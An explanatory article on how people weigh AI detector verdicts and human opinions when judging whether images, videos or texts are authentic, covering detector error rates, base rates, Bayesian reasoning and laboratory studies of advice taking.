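# How people weigh AI and human advice when judging whether something is authentic

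## What it means to judge authenticity with the help of advice

Judging authenticity with the help of advice means deciding whether a text, picture, video, voice or statement is genuine while drawing on an opinion besides one's own. That opinion used to come from another person, but now it often comes from an AI detector, a program that estimates whether an item is synthetic, altered or deceptive. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction study how much weight people give to human and AI advice, and how much weight each deserves.

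Suppose a newspaper editor receives a photograph of a flooded street and thinks it is real. A colleague agrees, but a detector returns "92% AI-generated". Whether the editor should trust the two human judgments over the detector's result depends on what the detector tests for, what the 92% means, and how often people and detectors are right about pictures of this kind.

### What "authentic" can mean

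An item is authentic if it is what its presenter makes it out to be. Usually the doubt is about origin, such as whether a camera took the picture, whether the student wrote the essay, or whether a human is speaking on the telephone. But a real photograph can still mislead if somebody changed it afterwards. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes images that had circulated online in connection with news and public claims. One is a photograph that somebody submitted as proof of having cleared a fire hazard. The place was real, but an AI edit had removed two parked vehicles. When the item is a person's statement, the doubt may instead be about sincerity, because a genuine recording can show someone lying.

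None of this settles whether the content is true. Yu and colleagues point out that a genuine photograph with the wrong date attached can support a false story. Their reviewers therefore counted an image as fabricated only on evidence about the image itself, such as a creator's disclosure or the original photograph. A fabricated image can also be made without intent to deceive. The collection includes generated pictures from advertising campaigns whose makers openly explained how they made them.

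Detectors do not always separate these questions. Yu and colleagues gave several general-purpose AI models a fabricated image of the Hollywood sign in a wildfire. Kimi K3 labelled it correctly, and its stated reasons included both irregular letters and flames and the fact that the sign had survived the fire. A GPT model accepted the image because the lighting and terrain were consistent with a real fire. An editor who already knew that the sign was still standing would learn less from Kimi's verdict than it seems, because the verdict rests partly on that fact.

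Even the question of whether a person or a machine wrote a text may not have a yes-or-no answer, because people edit what machines draft. In the experiment in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters judged five kinds of text, ranging from purely human to purely machine-written. They classified only 19% of the texts correctly and mistook 12 of the 30 purely human texts for mixtures.

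### What a detector reports

A typical detector gives each item a score between 0 and 1, which users may see as a percentage. A score near 1 usually indicates high confidence that the item is fake, a score near 0 high confidence that it is real, and a score around 0.5 uncertainty (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Is this real?*). Someone, usually the developer, picks a threshold, often 0.5, and the software labels every item that scores above it "AI-generated".

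A score of 92% means a 92% chance that the photograph is synthetic only if about 92 of every 100 items with that score turn out to be synthetic, and somebody has to check that. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues ran one detector on a set of videos, half of them real, and about 63% of its scores fell between 0.9 and 1. The detector caught 83% of the fakes, so fakes can account for at most 42 of those 63 percentage points. A third or more of the videos with near-certain scores were therefore authentic.

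Two rates describe how well a detector or a person judges authenticity. The hit rate is the share of synthetic items that the judge correctly calls synthetic, and the false positive rate is the share of authentic items that the judge wrongly calls synthetic. Neither rate means much without the other. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), a test of video detectors, FIRE had a hit rate of 100% because it labelled every video fake. A stricter threshold for calling an item synthetic reduces false positives but also reduces hits. In the same test, D3 caught 74% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 44% of the real videos. When its threshold was strict enough to hold the false positive rate at 1%, its hit rate was 1.3%.

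Researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate (the share of fakes detected) and the share of authentic items judged authentic. AUROC is also common. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen authentic item. Random guessing gives 50% on average for both measures.

The base rate is the share of synthetic items among the items someone has to judge. Most experiments set it at one half. In a newspaper's inbox it might be 2% or 40%, and the editor seldom knows the figure. The base rate matters because when nearly all items are authentic, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is low. Bayes' rule gives the exact proportion.

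### Measuring how far people follow advice

Psychologists study advice in the laboratory with a design called the judge-advisor system. A person, the judge, makes a first judgement alone, then sees advice, then makes a final judgement. Without the first judgement, the experimenter could not tell whether an editor who agrees with the detector followed it or already thought the same. The experimenter can also keep the advice the same and change only its supposed source, telling one group that a number came from a colleague and another that it came from software.

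When judgements are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, or WOA:

WOA = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose the editor first puts the chance that the photograph is synthetic at 30%, the detector shows 80%, and the editor settles on 60%. The editor has moved 30 of the 50 points between the first estimate and the detector's, so WOA = (60 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.6. A WOA of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, 0.5 means the judge settled halfway between the first estimate and the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted the advice fully. WOA falls below 0 when the judge moves away from the advice and rises above 1 when the judge overshoots it.

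The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. WOA therefore cannot measure the effect of the colleague who agreed with the editor, even though that advice may well have made the editor more confident. When the advice is close to the first estimate, the ratio becomes erratic. For example, an editor who starts at 30, hears 32 and ends at 40 has a WOA of 5. Analysts commonly drop or truncate such values. Whether a WOA of 0.6 is good or bad depends on how accurate the advice is.

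Weight of advice (WOA) does not fit yes-or-no verdicts. If an editor's answer is "real" and a detector's label is "AI-generated", there is no halfway point to move to. Experimenters instead report a switching rate, the share of initial disagreements with the advice in which the judge changed to the advised answer. If the judge switches in 25 of 100 disagreements, the rate is 25%. This measure misses changes in confidence, so a judge who goes from near-certainty to serious doubt but keeps the same answer counts as unmoved.

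### How accurate people and detectors are on their own

*As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found that people judging authenticity without help were right 55.5% of the time on average. The uncertainty interval ran from 48.9% to 62.1%, so the result is consistent with guessing. People did best with audio (62%) and worst with text (52%), but the intervals for the different media overlap so widely that the ranking means little.

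Newer reviews have barely changed the average. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still face images and found an average accuracy of 56.1%, this time reliably above chance. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 and thought them too different to pool. In 17 of them the researchers doubted that people could beat chance, and in six they concluded the opposite. In one small experiment in that review, participants who knew that their chat partner might be a program identified it about 85% of the time, compared with about 52% for participants who were not warned. Nearly every laboratory study gives such a warning, so the results may overstate how well people do when they are not on guard.

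An average accuracy near 55% also hides large differences between images. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, picked the most convincing of several Midjourney outputs for each prompt. The 165 participants averaged 54%, but accuracy on single images ranged from 26% to 87%. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, used unselected face images from five generators. Before any training, participants who judged single images got about 57% right when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a 2020 system, and about 89% right when they came from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a 2024 system whose faces tend to look too smooth and idealised. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a test in which 50,444 participants recognised 76% of synthetic and 74% of authentic photographs. So it is too strong to say that people cannot tell when an arbitrary picture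 is AI-generated. But someone trying to deceive an editor will choose the most convincing of many attempts, as Pavão did.

*Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a systematic review of forty studies, found that people outperformed detection software in some direct comparisons and did worse in others. A comparison by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues suggests that the result depends partly on the medium. They showed 2,203 undergraduates 200 faces each, half of them generated by StyleGAN2. The students scored 49%, while the better of two detectors scored 97%. With short videos, 1,901 undergraduates scored 63% and the better detector scored 49%. In the University of Florida's press summary, *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*, co-author Brian Cahill attributes the reversal to the richer cues in video.

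Both halves of that result rest on old material, a 2020 face generator and a 2020 collection of manipulated videos, and newer tests qualify each half. On still images, detectors lose much of their skill outside the collections developers usually test them on. One detector in the study by Yu and colleagues averaged 95% balanced accuracy on eight other collections but 61% on images that had actually circulated. General-purpose AI models did better than the purpose-built visual detectors, and the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the fabricated images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the real ones. Yu and colleagues did not test people on the same images, so the size of the software's lead over people there is unknown. Few photographs reach a newsroom without some processing, and in *REALIS* (2026), a test of 35 image detectors, even mild processing sharply worsened performance, mostly through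 false alarms on real images.

People have done better than the average detector at judging video. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors. People scored 74% and detectors 61% on a standard benchmark. On ordinary clips volunteers recorded at home, people scored 78% and detectors 54%. People's errors were mostly fakes they took for real, while detectors' errors were mostly real videos they flagged as fake.

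The edge looks smaller with fully generated scenes. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used muted clips of people speaking in public, made with seven recent generators. Viewers caught 53% of these fakes, compared with 75% in an earlier collection of face swaps and animated faces. Nine detectors had AUROC values between 44% and 70%, but training the best one on a single newer generator improved it considerably, which suggests that outdated training data is much of the problem. In other experiments, people's accuracy was 60% among 87 viewers (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026, *Synthetic Realities*) and 62.5% among 973 American adults who watched silent everyday scenes (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *Sure Enough to Share?*). Twenty reviewers in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), who could also answer "uncertain", did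 about as well. Only Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, report much higher accuracy, 76%, for clips of public figures with sound, where viewers could use what they knew about the speaker.

| Items | Source | Judge | Hit rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face images, 2020 generator | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | People | 31% | 33% |
| Face images, 2020 generator | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Better detector | 97% | 3% |
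| Manipulated videos, 2020 collection | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | People | 50% | 25% |
| Manipulated videos, 2020 collection | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Better detector | 83% | 86% |
| Images that circulated online | Yu and colleagues | Ten visual detectors, average | 28% | 12% |
| Images that circulated online | Yu and colleagues | Eight general-purpose models, average | 52% | 6% |
| Public-speaking videos, recent generators | Shykula and colleagues | People | 53% | 24% |
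| Everyday videos | Xue and colleagues | People | 62% | 37% |
| Crisis videos | *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | People | 60% | 23% |
| Videos of public figures | Chen and Goh | People | 72% | 21% |

A judge whose hit rate is no higher than their false positive rate cannot tell fake items from real ones. The undergraduates were in that position with the face images. Viewers in the study by Shykula and colleagues were in nearly the same position with clips from the image-to-video generator LTX 2.3, calling 25% of those fakes and 24% of the real videos fake. Three detectors reached AUROC values of 80% to 84% on the same generator's clips, so the software was picking up traces that people do not see. With clips like these, a colleague's second look can add very little, while even a mediocre detector's score is useful.

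### Confidence without feedback

People are not good at knowing when they are in that position. On average, participants in Xue and colleagues' study expected to get 62% right and did. Yet they placed themselves, on average, at the 63rd percentile of American adults, about 13 points above their actual standing in the sample. The average prediction was accurate only because individual errors cancelled out. The weakest quarter expected 59% and got 45%, while the strongest expected 64% and got 82%. Part of that pattern is an artefact, because with only 18 videos, luck helps decide who lands in which quarter. Still, average certainty in single judgements differed much less than accuracy, at 62% in the weakest quarter and 67% in the strongest.

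Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in other studies too. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), confidence exceeded accuracy on both of two deepfake collections, although participants rated it only once for each collection. Chen and Goh's participants were as confident about fakes as about real videos, but less accurate on the fakes. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, had 172 people judge both faces and voices. Accuracy was 65% for faces and 54% for voices, but confidence was about the same for both. People were somewhat more confident when they were right about faces, while their confidence about voices did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An editor who trusts their own judgment when they feel sure, and defers to the detector otherwise, is therefore relying on a feeling that is only weakly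 related to accuracy for faces and unrelated to it for voices.

People who judge authenticity rarely learn whether they were right, so they have little chance to improve through experience. Yu and colleagues note that proof of a small edit may take days to emerge, for example until a journalist finds the unedited picture or its maker describes what they altered. A fake that nobody exposes still looks like a real photograph. An editor who drops an authentic picture because of a detector's label will probably never learn that it was authentic. Pavão suggests that people remember the fakes they spotted but don't notice the ones that fooled them. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

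People can get better at judging authenticity when they are given the correct answers. Guo and colleagues had participants watch a short training video and then do practice questions with explanations, and accuracy rose significantly in 13 of 20 conditions. The 342 people who returned five months later showed no significant decline. The training had to fit the material, since general training lowered accuracy on single Stable Diffusion 3.5 images from 88% to 81%. An editor at work has no such answer key, so they cannot easily find out how often their own judgments, a colleague's or a detector's are wrong.

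## How much weight a detector's verdict deserves

If the editor knew how often each source was wrong, probability theory would determine how much weight each one deserves. Researchers judge whether people rely on advice too much or too little by comparing their reliance with that ideal weight. How they calculate it depends on whether the advice is a number or a verdict.

### Advice that comes as a number

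Suppose the editor and an archivist each estimate the year in which somebody took an undated photograph. Treat each estimate as the true year plus an error. Assume that both people are unbiased, so their errors average zero over many photographs. Assume also that their errors are independent, so that one person's error reveals nothing about the other's. If the editor moves a fraction w of the way towards the archivist's estimate, the variance of the final error (its average squared size) is

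(1 − w)² × own variance + w² × adviser's variance

Setting the derivative to zero gives the value of w that makes this smallest:

w = own variance / (own variance + adviser's variance)

This w is the ideal weight of advice. For two equally skilled people, w is 0.5. If the editor's errors have a standard deviation of 20 years and the archivist's 10, w is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. The final estimate then has a standard deviation of 8.9 years, slightly better than the archivist's alone. Weighting the two dates equally would give 11.2 years, worse than adopting the archivist's date.

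Any weight between 0.5 and 1.1 beats a plain average here, so the editor does not have to hit 0.8 exactly. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, a theoretical analysis, finds that weighting beats two simpler strategies, averaging and choosing the better estimate, if the judge perceives the difference in skill without error. The thesis chapter *Context of advice* explains that egocentric discounting, the tendency to favour one's own first judgement over equally good advice, means giving advice less than the ideal weight.

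Bias lowers the ideal weight. If the archivist dates every photograph ten years too late and the editor doesn't know it, the square of the bias adds to the archivist's variance, and the weight falls to 400 / (400 + 100 + 100) = 0.67. An editor who knows about the bias can subtract it and go back to 0.8. Consulting more people with the same bias does not remove it, because average judgements approach the truth only when bias is small or absent (Yaniv et al., 2012).

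Correlated errors make a second opinion less useful. With a correlation of r between the two errors, the ideal weight becomes

w = (own variance − r × own SD × adviser's SD) / (own variance + adviser's variance − 2r × own SD × adviser's SD)

At r = 0.5, the editor with the better archivist should give the archivist's estimate a weight of 1, because the editor's own estimate no longer adds anything. Two equally skilled people should still average their estimates, but they gain less. If both have a standard deviation of 20 years, averaging reduces it to 14.1 when their errors are independent but only to 17.3 at r = 0.5. For the same reason, each extra adviser helps less than the last, and the benefit shrinks faster the more the advisers' judgements correlate (*Why Are Experts Correlated?* reviews the evidence).

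### Advice that comes as a verdict

With a yes-or-no verdict, what matters is how far it should change the probability that the photograph is synthetic. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, the chance that an item is synthetic divided by the chance that it is authentic. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. After an alarm,

new odds = old odds × (hit rate / false positive rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more often the detector flags a synthetic item than an authentic one. A detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% has a ratio of 18. Multiplying prior odds of 1/9 by 18 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%, that a flagged item is synthetic. Counting gives the same answer: if 100 of 1,000 photographs are synthetic, the detector flags 90 of them and 45 of the 900 authentic ones, so 90 of its 135 flags are correct.

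The editor's own opinion also changes the odds. An editor might, for example, judge 60% of synthetic photographs to be synthetic, but also 30% of authentic ones. If this editor agrees with the alarm, the odds that the photograph is synthetic double (60/30) to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the editor thinks the photograph is real, the odds are multiplied by 40/70, because the editor judges 40% of synthetic photographs and 70% of authentic ones to be real. The odds then drop to 1.14 to 1, or 53%. The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates and for a stricter detector, with the hit rate at 90% throughout.

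| Base rate | Detector's false positive rate | Probability synthetic after an alarm | Editor agrees | Editor disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 27% | 42% | 17% |
| 10% | 5% | 67% | 80% | 53% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 95% | 85% |
| 50% | 5% | 95% | 97% | 91% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

In most experiments half the items are synthetic, so a participant who accepts every alarm from this detector will seldom be wrong. An editor who does the same when only 2% of items are synthetic will be wrong about nearly three alarms in four.

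The meaning of a percentage score also depends on the base rate. If a developer has confirmed that a score of 92% means a 92% chance that an item is synthetic in a test collection that was half synthetic, the score raised the odds from 1 to 1 to 11.5 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 11.5. In an inbox where 10% of items are synthetic, the same score means a probability of 56%. If only 2% are synthetic, it means 19%.

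The editor's colleague also thought the photograph was real. If the colleague is as skilled as the editor and judges independently, this second opinion multiplies the odds that the photograph is synthetic by another 40/70. At a 10% base rate, the probability drops from 53% to 40%, so two mediocre human opinions narrowly outweigh a good detector's alarm. At a 50% base rate, the photograph is still 85% likely to be synthetic.

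### When people and detectors use the same cues

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two judges' errors are independent among authentic photographs and also among synthetic ones. For example, the editor must be equally likely to misjudge an authentic photograph whether or not the detector flags it.

An editor's agreement with the detector is weaker evidence when both react to the same cue. Suppose both tend to flag unnaturally smooth skin, and some authentic portraits have passed through a phone's beauty filter. The editor may still wrongly flag 30% of authentic portraits overall, but 60% of those that the detector wrongly flags. If the editor also flags 60% of the synthetic portraits that the detector catches, agreement multiplies the odds by 60/60 = 1, so the probability that the portrait is synthetic stays at 67% instead of rising to 80%. Agreement may also add little if the editor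 reads the detector's verdict before looking at the picture, because the editor may just repeat it.

There is some evidence that people and detectors use different cues. In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with a model's prediction. They took seven hand-labelled features of the videos, such as blur or a flickering face, and calculated how much an ideal judge could gain by adding each one to the decisions people or the model had already made. A flickering face would have added the most to people's decisions and the least to the model's, so the model was already using a cue that people largely missed. Seeing the model's predictions closed only part of that gap. This difference is a reason to combine human and model judgments, but the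 result covers only one model and one set of videos.

### Alarms and all-clears

A detector gives an all-clear when it labels an item authentic or doesn't flag it. The likelihood ratio of an all-clear is (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false positive rate), which is 10/95, or about 0.105, for the example detector. An all-clear from this detector lowers the probability that the item is inauthentic from 10% to 1.2%, or from 50% to 9.5%.

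A detector's alarm and its all-clear deserve different weights because they depend mainly on different errors. If a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of authentic items, cutting the false positive rate to 1% raises the alarm's likelihood ratio from 18 to 90 but barely strengthens the all-clear. Raising the hit rate to 99% instead makes the all-clear ten times stronger, while the alarm's ratio rises only to about 20.

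A real detector's alarm can be much more informative than its all-clear. At the rates Yu and colleagues measured for Gemini 3.8 Flash (60% hits, 1.6% false positives), an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 37.5 and raises the probability from a 10% base rate to 81%, while an all-clear lowers it only to 4%. An editor should therefore give its alarms great weight and its all-clears little, which in human-factors terms means high compliance and low reliance. The better video detector in the study by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues flagged real videos slightly more often than fakes. Its alarm has a ratio just under 1, so the ideal response is to ignore it.

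### Costs and the threshold for action

The best decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on the probability. In an example from Guo, Hartline and colleagues, a person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without an umbrella and 50 for carrying one on a dry day, so they should carry it when the chance of rain exceeds one third. Someone who minds the rain less should carry it only at a higher chance, so the same forecast can lead two people to different decisions.

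The general rule for treating an item as synthetic is

threshold = cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of being fooled)

A teacher who thinks that accusing an honest student is nine times as bad as missing a machine-written essay should act only if the essay is more than 90% likely to be machine-written. At a 10% base rate, the likelihood stays below 90% even when the example detector flags the essay and the teacher agrees. For a bank clerk who hears a customer's voice request a large transfer, being fooled may be 19 times as bad as calling the customer back needlessly, so the clerk should call back if the chance of a fake is above 5%. If half of such calls were synthetic, the clerk should call back even after the detector gives an all-clear, because the chance of a fake would still be 9.5%.

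The consequences of a mistake should affect what people do, but not how likely they think an item is to be synthetic. A yes-or-no answer mixes the two. A participant who still answers "authentic" after an alarm may think the item is 60% likely to be synthetic but be reluctant to accuse anyone. An experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, reanalysed by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, suggests that people's answers do not always follow from their beliefs. Participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction, and no single probability cut-off linked the two. With the AI's help they did better than unaided people on the probabilities, but about the same on the yes-or-no predictions.

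### Measures of appropriate reliance

Because the ideal weight is hard to calculate outside worked examples, most experimenters look at right and wrong answers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures, both of which require a first answer before the advice:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice. A low value indicates underreliance.
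- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the first answer. A low value indicates overreliance.

Both leave out cases in which the advice matched the person's first answer, because then nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. An older method counts any final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance. It would count an editor who had already judged a fake to be real before the detector passed it, even though the detector didn't change the editor's answer. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used the older method, ten used the newer one, and two classified the influence of the advice as beneficial or detrimental. Results labelled "overreliance" are therefore not always comparable.

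The rates at which people accept right advice and reject wrong advice mean little separately. When Schemmer and colleagues asked people to tell genuine from deceptive hotel reviews, participants who saw plain verdicts switched to right advice 30% of the time and kept a right answer against wrong advice 72% of the time. They therefore switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as to right advice. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these participants mostly stuck with their first answers, whatever the quality of the advice. They had little reason to do otherwise, because the researchers had chosen reviews on which the advice was wrong half the time.

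In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use signal detection theory, a standard model of how people tell a signal from noise, to measure people's ability to tell good advice from bad separately from their general willingness to follow it. They compare how often people switch to right advice and to wrong advice. The gap between the two rates measures the ability, and their overall level measures the willingness. How willing people should be depends on whether they or the adviser is more accurate. On one set of hotel reviews, the software was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people would have done better by following it more. On book reviews, where people had to say whether the opinion was positive, they scored 88% and the software 84%. They were already about as willing to follow the software as they should have been, and could improve much only by getting better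 at spotting wrong advice.

All these measures grade people's reliance in hindsight. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object that it depends on how each case happens to turn out. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when a person defers to an adviser whose expected performance is better than their own. In the worked example, an editor who thinks a photograph is real should defer to the detector's alarm if they have no reason to fear one error more than the other, because at a 10% base rate a flagged photograph is 53% likely to be synthetic. The outcome-graded measure would record overreliance in the 47% of such cases where the photograph is real, even though deferring was the right decision.

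### Why averages cannot show calibration

Calibrated reliance means following advice in proportion to how likely it is to be right, both overall and case by case. An average weight of advice can't show whether a judge does this. If half the advice is correct, a judge who gives every piece a weight of 0.5 has the same average as one who fully adopts the correct half and ignores the rest, or one who adopts only the incorrect half.

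How often a person follows an AI's yes-or-no verdicts does not determine how accurate their decisions are. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe an AI that is right on seven of ten cases and a person who follows it on seven. If those are the seven correct verdicts, the person scores 100%. If the person overrides three correct verdicts and accepts all three wrong ones, the score is 40%. Someone who follows seven verdicts but cannot tell right ones from wrong ones would expect to score 58%, compared with 70% for following all ten. For that person, matching the rate of following to the AI's accuracy looks well calibrated but lowers the expected score by 12 percentage points. The AI's accuracy should inform how confident a person is in a verdict, and the person should then choose whichever answer is better given the consequences of being wrong.

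A score for "appropriate reliance" can rise without people getting better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (38%) than without (40%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not measurably depend on whether it was right. When advice is usually right, making people more inclined to follow it raises the score even if they get no better at spotting errors.

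Trust questionnaires are even further from measuring calibration. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have to. A trust rating of 5 out of 7 also doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy, so nobody can say whether it is too high.

### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. To measure the loss from poor reliance, they compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information correctly.

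An editor and a detector might disagree about whether each of 100 photographs is authentic. Half are clean copies, and the detector is right on 80% of those. The other half are heavily compressed, and it is right on 40%. Always following the detector gives 60 correct answers on average, and always following the editor gives 40. The baseline is the better of these, 60. An ideal decision-maker would follow the detector on the clean copies and the editor on the compressed ones, for 70 correct answers. Combining the two sources can therefore add at most 10 correct answers.

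Suppose the editor follows the detector 70 times but ignores compression, and gets 54 answers right. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow it exactly 70 times would do so on all 50 clean copies and 20 compressed ones, and get 66 right. The editor falls 16 short of the best possible score of 70. Four of those answers are lost by following the detector too often (reliance loss) and 12 by following it on the wrong photographs (discrimination loss). Telling this editor to trust the detector less would address only the smaller loss.

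The distinction changed how real experiments were interpreted. Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and suspected that its explanations made people rely on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their opinions. This poses a problem for Schemmer and colleagues' definition, which counts reliance as appropriate only if a person with advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. A student who accepted every verdict of the 97% accurate face detector in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study would not meet that standard, despite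 doing almost as well as anyone could.

The benchmark assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows how accurate each source is on every kind of item. The editor doesn't know this, so falling short of the benchmark shows room for improvement but doesn't prove that the editor reasoned badly. The benchmark can also be too high. If each photograph appears only once or twice in the data, an ideal decision-maker fitted to those data effectively knows the answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore also calculated a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and reached the same conclusions. They acknowledge another limitation, that the final answer must be either the person's or the AI's. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) identifies this constraint in reliance research generally. It rules out a compromise between two numbers, and it also rules out seeking more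 evidence, such as by telephoning the photographer.

Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real decisions, people see the case and the AI's verdict together, so they make no independent first judgement. Researchers therefore cannot count the disagreements these measures depend on.

*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the thesis cited above, raises a more basic objection. It accepts that participants in judge-advisor experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but argues that the same people must also live outside the laboratory, where being too trusting can do them serious harm. On that view, some apparent mistakes in experiments are cautious habits that the experiments give people no reason to use.

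## Laboratory experiments on advice from algorithms and from people

In laboratory experiments, people usually give advice less weight than it deserves. Psychologists first showed this with human advisers, and their results are the baseline for testing whether people treat advice from software differently.

### Advice from other people

Sniezek and Buckley introduced the judge-advisor system in 1995, and Harvey and Fischer published the first weights of advice in 1997. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) reviews this early work. Harvey and Fischer asked people to estimate how many cattle in Britain had caught a virus, using a map of the affected area and a colour showing how dangerous the virus was. After a practice period with correct answers, participants saw estimates labelled as other people's answers to the same task. They mostly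 gave this advice a weight between 0.2 and 0.3. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) paired people answering general-knowledge questions with either a good or a poor adviser and gave them feedback so they could work out which kind they had. Participants gave good advisers a weight of 0.52 and poor ones 0.26.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 129 samples, with 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.39, compared with the ideal of 0.5 for an equally skilled peer. The true average may be lower, since the pattern of results suggests that some studies with low weights went unpublished. Age, gender and national culture made no measurable difference, although few samples included children or people over 65.

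Egocentric discounting of this size adds little error when the adviser is a peer. If both people's errors have a standard deviation of 20, a weight of 0.39 leaves an error of 14.5, compared with 14.1 for equal weighting. Discounting adds more error when the adviser is better than the judge. People give more weight to advisers who seem better, but not nearly enough. Bailey and colleagues sorted the results by how the experimenters had described the adviser, and found average weights of 0.32 when the description suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. The archivist in the earlier example deserved a weight of 0.8, and a weight of 0.48 would leave the editor with an error of 11.5 years instead of 8.9.

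Across all the studies, the description of the adviser was also the only feature that independently predicted how much weight people gave the advice. Bailey and colleagues could classify only 35% of the results by whether the advice was accurate, so they left accuracy out of that analysis. The studies therefore show that an adviser's reputation influences people, but they offer little evidence on the effect of accuracy itself.

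### Why people hold back

Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation is that people know their own reasons but not their adviser's. An editor who thinks a photograph is real can point to the shadows, the street sign and the contributor's good record, but a colleague who says "looks fake to me" gives no reasons. If this explanation is right, people with few reasons of their own should take more advice, and Bailey and colleagues cite experiments in which they did.

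Another explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their first estimate and adjust it too little. Overconfidence may also play a part, because people who overrate their own ability will see little need for help. The three explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. Explaining the adviser's reasons should help if people lack them, and feedback on their own mistakes should help if they are overconfident.

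Early studies also found that people gave less weight to advice that was far from their own view, and researchers read this as stubbornness. Pálfi and colleagues describe a simpler possibility, that the effect of advice may grow with distance, but more slowly than the distance itself. Suppose an editor starts at 30%. Advice of 40% moves the editor 4 of the 10 points, a weight of 0.4, and advice of 90% moves the editor 12 of the 60 points, a weight of 0.2. The weight halves even though the editor moves three times as far. The results would show that people were rejecting very distant advice only if it moved them fewer points than moderately distant advice did. Most of the early studies sorted distance into two or three categories, which is too coarse to tell the two patterns apart.

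Pálfi and colleagues tested how British general practitioners use an algorithm's advice, using 23 descriptions of hypothetical patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The doctors estimated each patient's risk, saw the estimate from QCancer, an established risk calculator, and then estimated again. On average they gave the calculator's estimate and their own equal weight, and the calculator's influence did not fall substantially when the two disagreed. In an earlier interview study of 15 GPs, the experienced ones had said that they ignored the algorithm when it contradicted them. People's accounts of how they use advice may therefore differ from how they actually use it.

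People also take more advice when a question is hard or when they are unsure. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) found that the odds of people changing their first answer fell by about 44% for each standard deviation increase in their confidence in it. Taking more advice when unsure makes sense only if confidence tracks accuracy, which it barely does for faces and voices.

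### The same advice under different labels

Other experiments changed only the label on the advice. Önkal and colleagues (2009) had people forecast stock prices, then showed them a second forecast attributed to either a human expert or a statistical method. People gave the forecast more weight when it was attributed to the expert. They gave the statistical forecast a weight of only 0.28, even though the researchers had told them it was of good quality.

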